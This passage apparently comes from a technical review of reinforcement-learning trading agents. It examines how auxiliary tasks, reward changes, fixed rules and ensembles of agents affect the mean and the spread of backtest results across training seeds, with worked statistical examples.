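Ong and Herremans (2023), in *Constructing Time-Series Momentum Portfolios with Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested several volatility tasks one at a time. Their model learns portfolio weights for 78 futures directly from past data, without reinforcement learning, by maximising the Sharpe ratio. Extra outputs forecast each asset's volatility over the next 21 days.

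The five auxiliary tasks use different formulas to estimate volatility from daily prices. Ong and Herremans retrained the model every year and combined the yearly results into one backtest from 2000 to 2020. They scaled all portfolios to 10% volatility.

| Auxiliary task | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 36.5% |
| Close-to-close | 0.71 | 21.3% |
| Parkinson | 0.50 | 38.2% |
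| Garman–Klass | 0.70 | 34.8% |
| Rogers–Satchell | 0.57 | 18.7% |
| Yang–Zhang | 0.73 | 25.7% |
| All five | 0.81 | 21.0% |

Using all five auxiliary tasks together gave the highest Sharpe ratio and considerably reduced the largest loss, but two of the tasks lowered the Sharpe ratio when used alone. The formulas behind the five tasks estimate much the same thing, so it would be surprising if some truly helped and others hurt. Variation between training runs may explain part of these differences.

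The results can't show how large that variation is, because each version has only one backtest. Yearly retraining should reduce its effect, since each backtest combines 21 separately trained models. Suppose one year's Sharpe ratio varies across seeds with an SD of 0.5. If the years are independent, the whole backtest's Sharpe ratio would have an SD of roughly 0.5 ÷ √21 = 0.11, and the difference between two versions would have an SD of about 0.15. The gain from all five tasks was 0.12, so seed variation alone could produce it.

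### The same task with different weights

The newest of these studies shows how much the weight of the auxiliary loss matters. In *Foresee to Trade*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called FRPO to predict each asset's performance over the next five trading days relative to the rest of the portfolio. FRPO divides this relative performance by the asset's past volatility so that volatile assets don't dominate the loss. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

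The loss has a base weight of 4, which an "adaptive gate" adjusts during training:

weight = 4 × e^(−u/τ) × alignment

Here u is the predicted uncertainty and τ is its typical value early in training. The alignment factor ranges from 0.1 to 1 and measures whether the auxiliary and trading objectives push the shared layers in similar directions. If the directions are unrelated, the alignment factor is 0.5, which gives a weight of about 0.74 when u equals τ. At the same uncertainty, the weight drops to about 0.15 if the objectives consistently push in opposite directions.

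Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the agent on five portfolios, with ten seeds each. The table gives average total returns from January 2019 to August 2021.

| Portfolio | No auxiliary objective | Fixed weight | Adaptive gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJIA, 30 US stocks | 56.1% | 65.2% | 75.3% |
| TOPIX Core30, Japanese stocks | 21.7% | 40.5% | 48.5% |
| US technology and index funds | 158.9% | 164.2% | 173.6% |
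| Defensive US stocks | 57.4% | 56.1% | 70.2% |
| High-growth US stocks | 224.5% | 214.6% | 305.3% |

With a fixed weight, the auxiliary objective raised the average return in three portfolios and lowered it slightly in two, while with the gate it raised the average in all five. Two other ways of setting the weight worked less well. One reduced the uncertainty term's protection against noisy targets and lowered the average DJIA return to 44.0%, 12 points below the agent with no auxiliary objective. The other learned the weight and gave 57.2%, about the same as no auxiliary objective.

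These results are averages without standard deviations, so they don't show how reliable the gains are or whether the runs became more alike. A few exceptional runs can raise an average while widening the spread, as two of Lin and colleagues' 100 agents did. The gain of 81 points on the high-growth portfolio could come from better results in most runs or from very large gains in one or two. The ten individual returns for each version would show which happened.

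## Do reward changes or averaging several agents make trading results steadier?

Averaging separately trained agents is almost mathematically guaranteed to narrow the spread between runs, although it can't improve a poor average or remove bad luck that all the agents share. Changing the reward doesn't reliably narrow the spread. In one study, agents with a risk penalty in their reward varied far more across five seeds than agents that learned from profit alone. Building a fixed trading rule into the agent can also narrow the spread, because less of the agent's behavior then depends on training.

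### Three ways to change the reward

Profit is a noisy reward, so some researchers add an easier target. Nousi and colleagues describe a "price-trailing" reward for currency trading. The agent controls a price of its own, moves it up or down in small steps, and earns

1 − |own price − market price| ÷ (m × market price)

in addition to its trading profit. The margin m sets how closely it must follow the market. If m is 1% and the market price is 100, an own price of 99.5 earns 0.5 and an own price of 99 earns nothing. Following a price is easier than making money, so the agent gets more consistent feedback early in training.

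On 28 currency pairs, this reward raised the profit of PPO agents from 23.5% ± 2.0% to 28.6% ± 2.4%, and their Sharpe ratio from 3.59 ± 0.37 to 4.20 ± 0.43. The ± figures grew by about the same proportion as the averages. Nousi and colleagues don't define these figures or give the number of runs, but if they are standard deviations between runs, the agents earned more without becoming steadier.

Volatility scaling shrinks rewards in volatile periods, for instance by dividing each return by the current standard deviation, so that a few volatile weeks don't dominate the updates. *GIFT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a rule among seven optional reward rules. The paper tests removing all the reward changes together, so its results don't isolate the effect of volatility scaling.

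A third approach rewards the agent for its Sharpe ratio. The difficulty is that standard algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, and a Sharpe ratio is not a sum. An older method therefore pays the agent an approximation of how much each return changes the ratio. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, avoid the approximation by having the critic estimate the quantities from which the ratio follows. They track the number of remaining rewards n, their mean m and their variance v. Adding one earlier reward r changes these to

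- n + 1
- (nm + r) ÷ (n + 1)
- nv ÷ (n + 1) + n(r − m)² ÷ (n + 1)²

Suppose the remaining rewards are 1 and 3, so n = 2, m = 2 and v = 1. Adding an earlier reward of 5 changes the mean to 3 and the variance to 2.67, the same values as calculating them directly from 1, 3 and 5. The Sharpe ratio is then 3 ÷ √2.67 = 1.84.

Tang and colleagues tested PPO with this method on portfolios of 11 US sector indices, using five seeds. The mean Sharpe ratio was 1.12 (SD 0.92), compared with 0.29 (SD 1.22) for the older approximation and 0.48 (SD 0.79) for a method that rewards exact step-by-step changes in the ratio. The new method's SD lies between the other two, and with five seeds none of the SDs differ significantly. Its higher mean could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.27 against the method with the next-highest mean, by an unpaired t-test).

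These SDs are surprisingly large for portfolios built from the same 11 indices, which tend to rise and fall together. If the scores pool several test periods, some of the spread comes from differences between periods rather than between seeds.

### Why a calmer account does not bring runs together

A volatility penalty can't pull runs together directly, because a run that earns a steady 2% a year and one that earns a steady 20% both escape it. It can even create a spread where none existed. Suppose an agent invests a share w of its money, up to 100%, in a market with expected return μ and variance σ². It maximises

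μw − λσ²w²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives the best share, w = μ ÷ (2λσ²), unless that exceeds 100%.

Now suppose volatility is 20% and two runs have learned different estimates of μ, 3% and 7%.

| Penalty λ | First run invests | Second run invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 1 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 50 points |
| 2 | 18.8% | 43.8% | 25 points |

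Without a penalty, both runs invest everything, so their different estimates of μ don't affect how much they invest. Adding a penalty makes the amount each run invests depend on its estimate, so the amounts differ. A stronger penalty reduces that difference, but only because both runs hold more cash.

A penalty can also make runs converge on a bad policy. Tang and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, scoring it by the sum of its rewards minus their variance. A landing brings a large reward and a crash a large loss. Both raise the variance, so the agent learned to stay in the air until the attempt ended.

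### Risk penalties and a fixed rule on one index fund

*PPO-HRAP* directly compares these rewards. Its agents choose each day how much to invest in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and can also bet on its price falling. They trained on data from 2010 to 2017 and traded from 2020 to 2022. Each entry gives the mean over five seeds, with the SD in brackets.

| Agent | Total return, % | Sharpe ratio |
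|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 17.8 (0.6) | 0.34 (0.01) |
| PPO, variance penalty | −11.3 (10.6) | −0.37 (0.21) |
| PPO, drawdown penalty | 5.8 (20.1) | 0.13 (0.39) |
| SAC, profit only | 19.8 (9.0) | 0.86 (0.24) |
| PPO-HRAP | 27.3 (1.1) | 0.62 (0.06) |

Buying and holding SPY returned 17.6%, so the PPO agents trained on profit alone had nearly all learned to buy and hold. That explains why their returns varied so little, as in the example with λ = 0. The two penalties widened the spread of returns by factors of about 18 and 34, which are large enough differences to detect with five seeds.

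PPO-HRAP combines the agent's choice with a fixed rule:

position = 0.4 × agent's choice + 0.6 × rule's choice

The rule is to invest the whole account when prices have been rising and the VIX, an index of expected volatility, is not unusually high. When prices have been falling and the VIX is extremely high, the rule is to bet 80% of the account on a further fall. The rule is the same for all seeds, so if two agents' choices differ by 50 points, their positions differ by only 20. The reward also includes penalties for straying from the rule, trading, and deeper drawdowns.

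This reliably makes runs more alike, but the rule alone would not vary across seeds. The benchmarks don't include the rule alone, so the results can't show how much the learned 40% contributes.

PPO-HRAP had the highest mean return and SAC the highest mean Sharpe ratio. With five seeds, neither lead is conclusive (p ≈ 0.14 for return and 0.09 for the Sharpe ratio). The difference in spread is clearer, because SAC's SD was eight times PPO-HRAP's for return and four times for the Sharpe ratio. PPO-HRAP was not steadier than plain PPO, though it did more than buy and hold.

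All these comparisons are less certain because the paper's results are inconsistent. In its main comparison, which uses seed 42, the SAC agent had a maximum drawdown of 34.1%. The five-seed test also includes seed 42, but SAC's average drawdown there is 4.7%. A single drawdown of 34.1% would make the average at least 6.8%, even if the other four runs had none. The figures for the two penalised PPO agents conflict in similar ways. Either seed 42 gave very different results the second time, or one of the tables contains errors.

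### Rewards and features from a language model

GIFT uses a language model to supply a PPO agent with market knowledge. The model writes extra inputs, such as momentum and downside risk, and adds reward terms for goals such as diversification and smaller drawdowns. It revises this design based on how agents trained with it behave. The researchers then freeze the design and, for each six-month window, train a new agent on the first half and test it on the second.

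Wu and colleagues compared GIFT with plain PPO on three seeds. The table gives means, with SDs in brackets.

| Window | Return, PPO (%) | Return, GIFT (%) | Sharpe, PPO | Sharpe, GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | −3.8 (1.9) | 0.5 (2.4) | −0.36 (0.19) | 0.19 (0.32) |
| Late 2021 | 13.2 (1.0) | 13.3 (1.3) | 2.20 (0.12) | 2.28 (0.12) |
| Early 2022 | −25.7 (8.7) | −16.5 (4.0) | −1.69 (0.56) | −1.36 (0.18) |
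| Late 2022 | −22.3 (1.6) | −17.2 (6.8) | −2.00 (0.29) | −1.48 (0.46) |
| Early 2023 | 20.1 (6.4) | 21.8 (6.5) | 2.59 (0.58) | 2.74 (0.38) |
| Late 2023 | 8.6 (2.9) | 7.6 (2.6) | 1.21 (0.40) | 1.20 (0.19) |

GIFT won 65 of 90 comparisons, but these came from only 18 pairs of runs, one for each seed and window, compared on five metrics. The metrics for each run are calculated from the same account and tend to give the same result, so the 90 comparisons are weaker evidence than 90 independent ones would be.

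GIFT's SD was lower than PPO's in two of the six windows for return and in three for the Sharpe ratio. By geometric mean across the windows, it was about 21% higher for return and 20% lower for the Sharpe ratio. Both differences could easily be due to chance. With three seeds, one SD must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant, and the largest gap was in late 2022, when GIFT's SD was 4.3 times PPO's. Wu and colleagues label these results as coming from a technology portfolio, but the values are much closer to those they report elsewhere for a mixed portfolio.

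GIFT made the training reward much smoother. Wu and colleagues measured this by dividing the slope of the reward curve by the SD of its changes from one episode to the next, which gave 0.013 for plain PPO and 0.181 for GIFT. The comparison favours GIFT because its reward includes extra terms that may be easier to improve than profit. Even so, the smoother reward within each run did not visibly reduce the spread of test results across runs.

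The language model also adds randomness, since it might write a different design if someone repeated the process. If all three seeds used the same design for a given window, the SDs don't include this variation.

Giving agents extra information may make results steadier than changing the reward does. Nousi and colleagues trained PPO agents to trade 14 cryptocurrencies using prices, the sentiment of news and social media posts, or both. The average test profit was 9.68 ± 4.93 with prices alone and 10.55 ± 1.16 with both inputs. If the ± figures are SDs between runs, that fourfold reduction would be statistically significant with as few as four runs per version. They could instead measure differences between currencies, and the ± figure hardly changed on the training data (5.37 and 5.38).

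### A hundred experiments with different stocks

Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested CTRL, an agent that aims for a chosen average return with as little variance as possible. They ran 100 experiments, an unusually large number. In each one, the agent trades ten new stocks, drawn at random from a pool of 300, from 2000 to 2020, so the experiments are not 100 seeds of one configuration.

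The paper gives standard errors, so the SDs below are ten times the published figures (√100 = 10).

| Method | Mean annual return (SD) | Mean Sharpe ratio (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 12.2% (2.2) | 0.53 (0.10) |
| Equal amounts of each stock | 10.3% (1.9) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| PPO | 4.9% (4.5) | 0.30 (0.27) |
| DDPG | 4.2% (7.8) | 0.22 (0.31) |

The equal-weight portfolio involves no training, so its whole spread comes from the choice of stocks. CTRL's spread is about the same, which suggests that training added little variation. PPO's Sharpe ratio varied more. If the choice of stocks contributed an SD of 0.11 there too, the remaining SD would be √(0.27² − 0.11²) = 0.25. That remainder could come from seeds, from PPO being more sensitive to the choice of stocks, or from both. Running each method several times on the same ten stocks would separate the effect of seeds from that of stock choice.

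In theory, CTRL should give steady results. Its policy is a simple formula with one main weight per stock, not a large neural network. Huang and colleagues prove that these weights converge to a single optimum in an idealised market with constant average returns and volatility. The weights' average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n training episodes, so 100 times as much training leaves runs about a tenth as far apart. Real markets change over time, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

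### Averaging separately trained agents

A trader can also train N agents with different seeds and split the money equally among them. Unlike the networks in a value ensemble, these agents explore separately. Suppose each agent's return has standard deviation s, and any two returns have correlation ρ.

1. The variance of the average is the variance of the sum divided by N².
2. The sum's variance includes N individual variances, each equal to s².
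3. It also includes a covariance of ρs² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents.
4. The variance of the average is therefore [Ns² + N(N − 1)ρs²] ÷ N², which gives the same formula as for Sharpe ratios averaged over runs:

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N]

With s = 10 percentage points, ten agents give the following results.

| Correlation ρ | Calculation for ten agents | SD of their average | SD with unlimited agents |
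|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 × √(0.2 + 0.08) | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 × √(0.8 + 0.02) | 9.1 | 8.9 |

Averaging agents reduces the variation due to the seed but not the variation due to the market, and s here includes both. Separately trained agents share the market but not their random choices, so ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the market. When ρ is 0.8, the market contributes an SD of 8.9 points and the seed 4.5. Averaging ten agents cuts the seed's part to 1.4 but leaves the market's part unchanged, so the total SD barely falls.

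On a single test window, the market is the same for every run, so results vary only with the seed. The standard deviation of a ten-agent average is then 1/√10 of a single agent's, a reduction of 68%. A researcher who retrained the whole group would therefore get much more consistent results, but an investor would still face nearly all the original uncertainty about next year. The reduction is smaller if the agents share something that would change on retraining, such as initial weights or one design from a language model.

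Averaging several agents doesn't change the expected return. Suppose 30% of runs lose 40% and the rest gain 20%. The expected return is 2% whether one agent trades or ten. The group of ten is much less likely to lose 40%, but its failed agents still lose money. If the average agent loses money, a larger group is more likely to end with a loss.

Averaging has another limit when agents choose different stocks. Two typical Taiwanese PPO agents had only about three of their 15 stocks in common, so the combined portfolio of a large group would hold small amounts of most of the market. Its return would probably be close to that of an equal-weight portfolio, minus trading costs.

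Combining the agents' positions in one account can lower those costs, because one agent's order to buy a stock cancels out another's order to sell it. But if the agents vote on which 15 stocks to hold, a small change in the votes can still replace a stock, and the variance formula no longer applies exactly.

A simpler kind of averaging needs only one agent. PPO and CTRL learn policies that choose actions partly at random, but a trader can use the policy's average action instead. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their model, which has no trading costs, this leaves expected wealth unchanged and never increases its variance.

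Some trading "ensembles" select one agent instead of averaging several. Nousi and colleagues describe one that trains agents with PPO, A2C and DDPG, then every three months puts the agent with the best recent Sharpe ratio in charge of the whole portfolio. Three months is too short to measure skill well, so the choice may depend largely on luck. They also describe distillation, in which several agents train on different currencies and a single new network learns to copy their actions. Trading then requires only one network, but copying doesn't guarantee similar results, since the Taiwanese agents that imitated a single momentum rule still earned very different returns.

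None of these trading studies trained several complete groups of agents to see how much the groups' results differed. As an easy first test, someone could divide Lin and colleagues' 100 agents into ten groups of ten and compare the groups' returns. If each agent trades a separate account, however, we can already predict the result with arithmetic. The more useful experiment would combine the agents' votes in each group before each trade and repeat the comparison on several test windows.
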